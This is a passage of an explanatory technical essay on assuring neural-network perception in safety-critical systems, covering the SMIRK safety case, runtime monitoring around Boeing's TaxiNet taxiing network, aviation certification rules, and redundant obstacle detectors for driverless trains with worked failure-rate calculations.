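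SMIRK's safety case gives this objection some support. AMLAS provides an argument with the top claim already written, and developers fill in the evidence. The requirements set a limit of 1%, but the test used 3%, and the result fell between the two. A collision at almost full speed counted as a pass. None of this suggests bad faith, and the developers had little to gain from it, since SMIRK will never carry passengers. But people who expect a system to pass can easily overlook such discrepancies.

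One argument for safety cases is that engineers have to decide whether a system is safe enough with or without one, and a written argument at least lets others see their reasoning. Lee and colleagues similarly describe safety cases as a discipline for reasoning under uncertainty, with explicit claims and evidence. Readers can see the discrepancies in SMIRK only because its developers published the requirements next to the results, down to the number of misses for each figure, instead of just stating that the system had passed its tests.

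This defence depends on a critical reader who has access to the evidence and the power to reject the case. SMIRK's developers used a separate company for verification, which helps catch errors in the model, but that company also tested against the 3% limit. An assessor could require developers to set every limit before testing and to state which results would stop the release. Public access to the evidence will be harder to obtain for commercial systems. Even for a simulated car, Borg and colleagues found the industrial partners very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, and the team removed most traces of which company contributed what.

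## Camera-guided taxiing: watching the network while it runs

SMIRK's developers gathered most of their evidence before the system drove, and in operation they relied mainly on one check for unfamiliar objects. Aviation engineers have taken checks during operation much further for a slower task, steering an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Boeing's experimental system uses a neural network called TaxiNet to estimate two numbers from a camera image. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

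The safety goal is easy to state. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues took two requirements from their industrial partner: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. But no specification defines which images must produce an estimate of 2 metres, because the same position looks different in sunshine, rain and dusk. Checking the estimates against the limits would not help either, because TaxiNet's outputs are scaled to always lie within the safe range (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023), so the network can report a safe position when the aircraft is outside those limits.

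Testing finds some of these failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator, looked for the causes of its failures and retrained it, which eliminated several of them. Such tests can't show how many failures remain, so engineers have also looked for ways to keep the aircraft safe when the network is wrong.

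### A trusted system around an untrusted network

Runtime assurance limits the harm a learned component can do when nobody can prove it correct. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, thoroughly verified controller backs up a more capable one that engineers trust less. The standards body ASTM International adapted the idea for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the design on behalf of the group that revised the standard.

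The learned component is the "complex function". A safety monitor checks its outputs, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, and a switch selects which commands reach the controls. If the monitor detects a problem, the switch gives control to a recovery function, which for a taxiing aircraft might simply brake. An input manager checks the data that all these parts receive, so that a corrupted signal cannot disable the monitor along with the network.

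Under runtime assurance, these parts must meet the assurance level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. If a steering failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function all need the highest level. Developers can then retrain the network after certification with few changes to the evidence.

The standard also requires developers to have, for every situation in which the network may operate, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. For instance, if the only monitor relies on satellite positioning, developers must either add another monitor for places where buildings block the signal or prohibit the aircraft from using the network there.

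### Two demonstrations

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace built such a system around Boeing's taxiing network, in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without the network. The preferred monitor adds up velocity measurements from GPS. The second finds the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS monitor's position. If both fail, the third, an inertial monitor, continues from the last good position using measured accelerations.

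A selector picks the monitor with the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft is less likely to stop unnecessarily and block the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, so that the aircraft can resume after a temporary problem. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs satisfy them.

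To provoke failures, they used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used for taxiing at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the architecture can work, but Cofer gives no rates for missed failures or unnecessary stops.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, NASA, 2024) describes tests of a similar system in a flight simulator. Each run down the runway took about three minutes, so the researchers used a statistical model to choose tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The network's training images were all from 9 am. It performed satisfactorily in the morning and even better around noon, but after 2 pm the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway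 and the system practically stopped working.

He and Schumann turned such findings into 28 monitoring rules, which a program checks using signals it reads once a second. One rule allows the system to operate only between 9 am and 2.30 pm. This rule is easy to check, but performance was already dropping in the last half hour of that window. The time of day is also a crude substitute for the sun's position, which varies with the date. The shadow's position depends on the runway's direction as well.

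The design also includes a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt on the camera lens. If dirt appears in a critical part of the image, the monitor switches to this network. By F3269's definition, the second network is no more trustworthy than the one it replaces, and the argument for using it relies on simulations of similar conditions. The design therefore keeps a conventional fallback in case neither network is suitable.

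### What the monitors miss

An out-of-distribution check measures how unusual an image is, often with an autoencoder like SMIRK's. It can detect heavy rain or darkness, sometimes before the estimate goes wrong. But it can also flag harmless images and miss familiar-looking ones that mislead the network, such as an image in which a long crack in the tarmac resembles the centreline. The check also takes time. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a taxiing simulation that uses an autoencoder. Based on the layer sizes, the autoencoder needs about 8.5 million multiplications per image if it reads the same reduced image as the position network. The position network needs about as many, so the check roughly doubles the computing time.

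Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's internal values instead. They extracted rules that link patterns in TaxiNet's last layers to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and rejected images that produced such a pattern. The network computes these values anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. With headings sorted into left, straight and right, TaxiNet was correct for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. According to the published counts, the check rejected 1,143 images that TaxiNet had classified incorrectly, but it also rejected 840 classified correctly and passed 2,190 classified incorrectly.

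After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. If images failed the check independently, three in a row would fail only 0.6% of the time, but rejections probably cluster, as SMIRK's misses did.

Comparing the network with other sensors can reveal an error even when nothing in the image indicates one. The alarm threshold has to allow for normal errors in both the network and the other sensor. If the network may be wrong by up to 1.3 metres and GPS by up to 1 metre, they can differ by 2.3 metres without a fault. With the threshold at 2.3 metres, the network could be wrong by up to 3.3 metres without triggering the alarm, if GPS is off by 1 metre in the same direction. Sensors can also fail together. Low sun may blind both TaxiNet and the conventional line detector, since they use the same camera. An inertial estimate doesn't depend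 on light, but it drifts. An error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration grows to a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 2 metres after 20.

A monitor can also compare each estimate with earlier ones. He and Schumann's rules reject outputs that jump around, stay frozen or make the aircraft weave, but they don't catch a steady error. The arithmetic is trivial, but recognising a pattern takes several readings, or several seconds at one reading a second.

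Another family of monitors estimates the network's uncertainty. Developers can train several networks and measure how far their answers differ, or run one network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Each additional answer needs another pass. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds, 20 passes take 200, during which an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s travels a metre. That delay is tolerable in taxiing but not in emergency braking. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, discusses a comparison of several such methods for image classifiers. All did better than the network's ordinary confidence score, but none was best overall, and the more cautious ones also rejected more correct answers. Comparing several networks can also miss errors, because networks trained on similar data can give the same wrong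 answer.

Finally, a monitor can check where the aircraft is and where it is heading without using the network. This covers deviations from any cause, including a broken steering actuator, but it requires a reliable position estimate and reacts only once the aircraft has begun to stray.

### When to raise the alarm

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers the fallback. Conformal prediction calculates this threshold from recorded failures. Its guarantee does not depend on how the network works or how good the score is, but a poor score causes many false alarms.

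Sinha and colleagues tested the method on simulated taxiing. They trained the position network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Every run began in clear weather, but in about a third of them darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise set in after 13 to 19 seconds. In one series of 20 runs with heavy rain and no monitor, the aircraft left the runway every time.

The developers defined a fault as an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees, and recorded the autoencoder's score at the first fault of each calibration run. Suppose they have 19 scores and set the threshold at the lowest. If the next fault arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The monitor misses the fault only if its score is the lowest, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 20. With more recorded faults, the developers can disregard a few of the lowest scores and set a higher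 threshold, which reduces false alarms.

In general, if they have recorded n faults and choose to tolerate a share δ of misses, the probability of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

D measures how much the faults in service differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms even with a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed.

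These are good results for so few calibration runs, but much stronger guarantees would require far more recorded faults. Developers would need about a million to guarantee at most one miss in a million faults, because of the term 1/(n + 1). The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If snow caused 4% of the faults, the monitor could miss all of those faults and still satisfy a 5% bound.

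D is the hardest term to justify. In the experiment it was zero, because the simulator drew the weather for calibration and testing from the same distribution. At a real airport, nobody knows D in advance. If one fault in ten came from low sun, which the calibration runs did not include, D could be as high as 0.1, and a 5% bound would become 15%.

### Stopping before the edge

An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can still stop on the runway. In its simplest form, the condition is

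t(detect) + t(switch) + t(recover) < d / (v · sin θ)

The right-hand side is the time an aircraft takes to reach the edge from distance d, moving at speed v and pointing towards the edge at an angle θ.

In Sinha and colleagues' simulation, the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and the edge is 6 metres from the centreline. The controller works in one-second steps and plans five seconds ahead. If detection and switching take one step each, and braking evenly to a standstill takes the full five seconds, the aircraft needs seven seconds to stop. An aircraft that appears to be on the centreline may really be 1.3 metres to one side, 4.7 metres from the edge. If it also points 7 degrees towards the edge, it drifts sideways at 0.61 m/s and gets there in 7.7 seconds, slightly longer than the seven it needs to stop.

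The condition is somewhat pessimistic because the sideways drift slows as the aircraft brakes. Adding up the sideways distance gives a more accurate answer. The table assumes a constant heading until the aircraft stops. It also treats the aircraft as a point, so the wheels would need an additional margin.

| Speed | Angle towards the edge | Detection and switching | Braking | Time to edge at constant speed | Final distance from centreline |
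|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7° | 2 s | 5 s | 7.7 s | 4.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 10° | 2 s | 5 s | 5.4 s | 5.2 m |
| 5 m/s | 15° | 2 s | 5 s | 3.6 s | 7.1 m (off the runway) |
| 2.5 m/s | 15° | 2 s | 2.5 s | 7.3 s | 3.4 m |
| 5 m/s | 7° | 11 s | 5 s | 7.7 s | 9.5 m (off the runway) |

Halving the speed keeps the aircraft on the runway at 15 degrees, which is the reason for Cofer's SLOW command. The last row applies one of He and Schumann's rules, which forbids an aircraft near the edge from pointing outwards for more than 10 seconds. On this runway the alarm would come too late, but He and Schumann allowed a deviation of 40 feet (12.2 metres), which would leave enough room at the same speed. Such a rule is therefore safe only for a particular speed and runway width.

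Sinha and colleagues build the timing condition into the controller. At every step, the controller plans one path that continues along the runway and another that stops the aircraft using only its speed sensor. Both paths begin with the same command, which the controller may choose only if the stopping path stays on the runway for every estimation error within the permitted limits. If the alarm comes one step later, the aircraft follows the stopping path it already has and does not need the new position estimate, which may be wrong.

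A second simulation shows why the controller has to plan for a failure before it happens. In it, a drone lost its position estimate while crossing a road. When the controller planned an emergency landing only after the failure, the drone came down on the road. With advance planning, the drone slowed and crossed only after it had found a path to a safe landing place on the other side. This simulation assumed a perfect monitor, and the theory assumes that the remaining sensors are always right.

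### Replacing the camera with a table

A monitor does not tell its developers how often the whole system will fail. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran could run the networks on every rounded input and follow the aircraft's movements over time, but nobody can list all the images of a taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore took the camera and the network out of the model and replaced them with a table of measured error probabilities. This is their table for the heading:

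| Actual heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centreline, divided into five classes. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random according to these probabilities, applies the controller's rules and moves the aircraft. This makes the model a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. A standard program can calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps.

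Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The two tables and the controller's rules give a 26.6% chance of an unnecessary right turn, mainly because TaxiNet often estimates that a straight aircraft points left. After that turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, with a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which would take it past the 35-degree limit in this coarse model. The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The program adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and one calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation time, because the model contains the tables instead of the network.

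Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the check on internal values lowered the probability of both kinds of failure. For all their results, they explicitly assume that the images in service come from a distribution that never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it.

The Markov chain also assumes that the network's error at a given position is independent of its earlier errors. In reality, errors caused by something like a shadow tend to persist and push the aircraft in the same direction.

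The table can also understate the rate of errors it lists as zero. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left produced the estimate "right", but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out errors that never occurred in the test images. The calculation could not go beyond four steps within the two-hour limit.

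### What happens when the light changes

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues tested how much the assumption of unchanging conditions matters. They divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark and made a separate error table for each group. The network estimated the heading class correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointing straight.

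| Light in the first and last 20 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table gives a figure ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. With this table, the light in the model changes at random from one step to the next, so long runs of dark images almost never occur.

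A monitor would have to detect the consistent errors that TaxiNet makes in dark images. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated its position and heading correctly in 499 dark images, but in 621 it estimated that the aircraft was pointing to one side. A check for sudden jumps in the output would probably miss this error, but a comparison with GPS could reveal it once the aircraft had drifted far enough.

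Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any order of light and dark. If the probability of failure in each stretch of taxiing is at most ε from any permitted starting condition, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Even with ε = 1%, the bound reaches 47% after 64 stretches. As with CUBICS, the developers have to list the conditions beforehand.

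In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the monitor. Their framework learns monitors that take context into account, so a monitor could use different criteria at noon and at dusk. But F3269 requires the monitor to be at least as well assured as the function it protects, so using a learned monitor means having to assure a learned component, which runtime assurance was meant to avoid.

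### The monitor needs a specification too

Goodloe objects in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that runtime monitoring, like testing and formal proof, needs "actionable specifications". A program can check whether an aircraft stays inside a geofence, because coordinates define the boundary, but it cannot check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, which is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian. Cofer asks whether the monitors and the fallback can really be simpler to verify than the network.

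Forsberg and colleagues, several of them at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, concluded in 2020 that both the network's function and its monitors would be extremely difficult to design for a real safety-critical system. They would reserve neural networks for the most valuable uses. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees and recommend aiming for statistical ones. The conformal bound is a statistical guarantee, and its reliability depends on how closely the recorded faults match those in service.

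Goodloe raises this objection but also gives a reply that works well for taxiing. Engineers can sometimes specify safe behaviour through other parts of the system, even if they cannot specify the learned component. The runway edge has known coordinates, and "less than 6 metres from the centreline" means the same in any weather, so the monitor only needs a reliable measurement of position.

The aircraft uses GPS for monitoring rather than steering, partly because a monitor can tolerate larger errors than a controller. An error of 1 metre still leaves a useful margin when the edge is 6 metres away, but it would make the aircraft follow the centreline poorly. A monitor can also be unavailable for short periods, as long as the aircraft slows down or stops when no other monitor can take over. If GPS were always available and accurate to a few centimetres, the case for the network would be much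 weaker.

The reply also depends on that independent measurement. An emergency braking system has no map of where pedestrians are, so its monitors must rely on sensors that have their own recognition problems.

### Rules for certification

Conventional avionics software follows the DO-178C guideline, which requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers cannot trace the weights of a neural network to requirements. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with its first usable guidance on machine learning, limited to Level 1 applications, which assist a human. He and Schumann based their analysis on the concept paper's objectives. These require applicants, for example, to identify the operating conditions that determine the choice of data and to give measurable guarantees for inputs outside the training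 set. Applicants must also decide whether gaps in this evidence call for additional risk mitigation, which He and Schumann provide with their runtime monitor.

A second edition of the paper, published in March 2024, added Level 2, in which humans and AI systems work as a team. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). EASA has used taxiing as one of its test cases. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated experimental taxiing and runway safety systems in a joint project with EASA to work out the regulatory requirements. One of the test aircraft was a Cessna Caravan.

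The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up committees on AI in 2019 and have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. Under F3269, developers of unmanned aircraft can instead leave the network uncertified and present evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, provided the certification authority accepts that these cover every situation in which the network will operate.

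## Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains: combining detectors that can each fail

The rails steer a driverless train, but it still has to stop for obstacles on the track. Driverless metros largely avoid this task because walls and platform doors keep people and objects off the track. On an open line, an obstacle detector has to watch the track in place of the driver, and no rule book lists every object that counts as an obstacle. In *safe.trAIn*, a talk on the German research project of that name, Zeller (2025) says obstacles "include, but are not limited to" trees, rocks, cars, trucks, other trains, flooding and landslides. The detector must also work out which track an object is on, since a person on a platform is not an obstacle.

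Rail demands very low hazard rates. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, assessed a detection system for freight trains with no staff on board (grade of automation 4, or GoA 4). They allow at most one missed obstacle in ten million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is level 3 of the four safety integrity levels in the rail standards. They consider level 3 strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. No single learned detector comes near this rate, so they combine several.

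### Seeing far enough to stop

A freight train brakes far more gently than a car. Suppose it slows by 0.5 m/s², and five seconds pass between the moment an obstacle comes into view and the moment the brakes take full effect. The detector must then recognise the obstacle from at least 5v + v²/2a away:

| Speed | Distance covered in 5 s | Braking distance | Sight distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
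| 40 km/h | 56 m | 123 m | 179 m |
| 80 km/h | 111 m | 494 m | 605 m |
| 120 km/h | 167 m | 1,111 m | 1,278 m |

At these distances, detection range matters much more than computing speed. During an extra 100 milliseconds of computing, a train at 80 km/h travels only 2.2 metres. If the detector can recognise a person 700 metres away, 9.3 seconds remain for deciding and applying the brakes. If it can recognise the person only within 500 metres, 0.3 seconds remain. In an image from SMIRK's camera, a child 700 metres away would be less than 2 pixels high.

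Gleirscher and colleagues limit their assessment to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

### From one channel to six

Each channel in the design has its own camera and a program that reports whether there is an obstacle. Two channels form a module, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, so the module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. Three such modules feed another voter, which stops the train unless all three report no obstacle, so the system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

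The assessment begins with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazard down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that engineers have developed the conventional hardware and software rigorously enough to leave no design errors, so the remaining causes are hardware failures and misclassified images. They calculate the effect of both with a Markov chain, the type of model that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for taxiing. They find that hardware and voter faults have so little effect that the probability of a module missing an obstacle is very nearly the product of its two channels' miss rates.

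They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, having concluded from published results that neither type of detector gets below 2%. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice every 24 hours. The hazard rate is then

(2/24) · (0.04²)³ ≈ 3.4 · 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 290 times better than the limit. A single module would not meet the limit, because its rate calculated from the same inputs would be 1.3 · 10⁻⁴ per hour, although the paper gives 6 · 10⁻⁵.

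The assumption that a train meets an obstacle every 12 hours is probably cautious. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) studied 921 incidents recorded over about two years on a European regional network. Combined with their estimates of train numbers and running times, this gives roughly one incident per train every 800 hours.

The assessment does not cover false alarms, which this voting scheme makes more frequent because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel processes ten images a second and falsely detects an obstacle in one image per million, the train would make about five unnecessary stops in 24 hours. A real system would have to confirm detections over several images, and the long sight distances leave some time for this.

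### Estimating the miss rate

The 4% is an assumption, but Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to test it. They divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, because counting misses takes too many images when the rate has to be very low. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. For the conventional channel, a class contains the images that follow the same path through the program.

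Testers then draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of stickers. For classes with probabilities p₁ to pₗ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) · … · (1 − e^(−pₗx))] dx

For 100 equally common classes, this gives 519 images. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network. Otherwise, the testers suppose that there is one more class, of obstacles the network misses, and calculate how many draws would probably reveal it. If it does not appear in that many draws, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

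This method still needs large samples for rare obstacles. If the hidden class makes up one obstacle image in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 independent images for a 95% chance of seeing it, the same number as for simple counting. Redundancy is attractive because confirming a miss rate of a few percent takes far fewer images. Each channel needs only a modest test, and if the channels fail independently, multiplying their miss rates gives the much lower rate at which they all miss the same obstacle.

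### Misses with a common cause

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases. Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that makes both fail together. That cause adds 0.1%, and the remaining independent misses add less than 0.01%, so the pair misses about 0.11% of obstacles. This is still better than a single detector, but about ten times worse than if all the misses were independent.

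Extra channels do little about shared causes. The table repeats the freight-train calculation with a tenth of each channel's misses common to all channels.

| Arrangement | Missed, if independent | Hazard rate per hour | Missed, with a tenth shared | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 · 10⁻³ | 4% | 3.3 · 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 0.16% | 1.3 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.53% | 4.4 · 10⁻⁴ |
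| Three modules (six channels) | 4 in a billion | 3.4 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.40% | 3.3 · 10⁻⁴ |

If a tenth of each channel's misses are common to all six channels, the system exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 3,000. To meet the limit, the six channels together may miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million, so at most three in 100,000 of a channel's misses may be common to all. Even if an obstacle appeared only once every 800 hours, a system with a tenth of misses in common would exceed the limit by a factor of 50.

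Several things are likely to make learned detectors fail together. Networks trained on the same images have the same gaps, and if the labellers overlooked people lying on the track, every network learns to overlook them. Fog, low sun and darkness affect all the cameras on the train. Some objects are also hard to recognise, such as a person in dark clothes in front of a dark embankment. If 2% of obstacles are hard and each of two detectors misses half of these at random but finds all the others, each detector misses 1% overall. Together they miss 0.5%, which is 50 times the product of their miss rates, even though neither influences the other.

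Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that averages can hide such cases in rail too. A second detector of the same kind may add very little in these cases.

Gleirscher and colleagues address the shared causes of failure partly by giving the two channels of each module separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies, so that a single hardware fault cannot disable both. In bad weather, they expect at least one channel to detect that its images show only grey or noise and to stop the train. Light fog is harder to handle, because it can hide a person 600 metres away while the nearby track stays clearly visible.

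For the programs themselves, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test but do not report running it. An existing method finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a χ² test then checks whether the two channels' pixel patterns are independent. If they are not, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. This test does not measure whether the channels tend to fail together. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the person, which would make their patterns dependent, and detectors that use different pixels can still miss the same person.

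A more direct test is to run both detectors on the same obstacles and count the joint misses. If each detector misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles, we would expect one joint miss if the misses were independent and about 11 if a tenth of each detector's misses had a shared cause, so the test would probably reveal the dependence. But showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1.2 in a million would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss, and redundancy was meant to make tests of that size unnecessary.

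Engineers therefore also argue from the design that the detectors share few causes of failure. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The safe.trAIn architecture that Zeller describes uses both cameras and lidar, combines learned and conventional detectors, and compares their results with a map. Lidar does not need daylight and measures shape instead of colour, so dark clothing at night should be less of a problem. But fog can also impair lidar, and few of its laser points hit a small, distant object.

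Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend writing such doubts into the safety argument as "defeaters" (reasons why a claim might be false) and answering each one. For the claim that the detectors fail independently, one defeater would be that both learned from the same recordings. The developers could answer it by training the detectors on separate data and counting the obstacles that both miss.

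### The driver as the specification

Another way to make up for the missing specification is to require the detector to perform as well as a competent driver. EU Regulation 402/2013 allows developers to justify a risk by following accepted codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already proven in use, or explicitly estimating the risk. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as the comparison system. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the federal railway authority, but do not speak for it.

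The comparison system must have similar functions and interfaces, and Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A detector with different inputs, such as lidar, must be at least as safe, but its developers must show this through a different comparison or method. The sensors that contribute most to the detectors' independence are therefore harder to compare with a driver.

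The comparison also requires figures for how well drivers perform. In published German field experiments, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day, or 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket, and less than 60 metres at night. With the braking figures above, a train could stop within 240 metres from about 47 km/h, and within 60 metres from about 20 km/h. Detection is still useful at higher speeds because the horn can warn the person. At 80 km/h, someone 240 metres ahead has almost 11 seconds to leave the track.

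Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 measurements from two simulators, where 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange or brown cube near the track. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, found that the cube's size, its contrast and the train's speed all affected reaction times. These drivers expected cubes and on some routes met eight in half an hour, whereas a driver on a real railway may go weeks without meeting an obstacle. The published data also omit how many cubes the drivers missed, so they do not give the miss rate that a detector would have to match.

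Lahneche and colleagues used accident records instead. Nobody records most of the obstacles that trains avoid, so they had to estimate how many there were. They assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves, which makes the collision rate in those conditions equal to the obstacle rate. Straight track in daylight accounted for 41.55% of train running but only 33.72% of the 611 accidents they could use. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

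1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28%

The 95% interval runs from 16% to 40%. Over all conditions, the estimate falls to 12%.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. If drivers sometimes stop in time in a gentle curve, there were more obstacles than the calculation assumes, and it underestimates drivers. It also underestimates them if more people walk on the tracks by day than at night. The calculation leaves out braking that makes a collision less severe but doesn't prevent it. Four of the six researchers work at Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low baseline.

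The 28% also combines missed obstacles with obstacles that drivers saw too late to stop, so it would be a poor target for a detector that can see further than a driver. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, write that a simple assumption of one human error per thousand hours leads to comparatively strict requirements, while the accident figures would justify much looser ones.

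In interviews for *Beyond object identification* (2024), 33 train drivers described how, besides spotting objects, they anticipate what will happen next, such as whether a person near the track is likely to step onto it. A comparison based on cubes does not measure this. In *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, Braband expects many hazards to need an explicit risk analysis because there are no rules or comparison system for them.

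### What safe.trAIn achieved

The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and developed a safety argument for a driverless regional train. The train was a concept that the partners tested in simulation. Their target was a 1% probability of missing an obstacle, which Zeller describes as "overall as good as driver".

This target makes redundancy much easier to justify. The two-channel module in the table, with a tenth of misses shared, misses 0.53% of obstacles and would meet the target. About 300 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% is more than 8,000 times the joint miss rate that the freight-train limit allows, and most of this difference comes from the choice of specification. As with SMIRK's averages, the figure could also hide a rare group, such as people lying on the track, that the detector never finds.

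The safety argument works through 22 known weaknesses of machine learning, such as wrong labels and poor robustness. For each, the developers define a requirement they can check and collect evidence that they have dealt with it. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that suitable methods exist for most of them, but that the project could not demonstrate success for four:

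- The team could not show that the difference between simulated and real images was harmless.
- Reliable performance in rare situations requires a way to find those situations first, and a monitor that recognises unfamiliar ones.
- The project did not address how to show that the model's remaining uncertainty is acceptable.
- Methods for detecting gradual changes in the input data during operation exist, but the team had not applied them to the train.

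The first two also weaken any safety argument based on redundancy, because detectors trained on the same simulated images may all fail when real conditions differ from the simulation.

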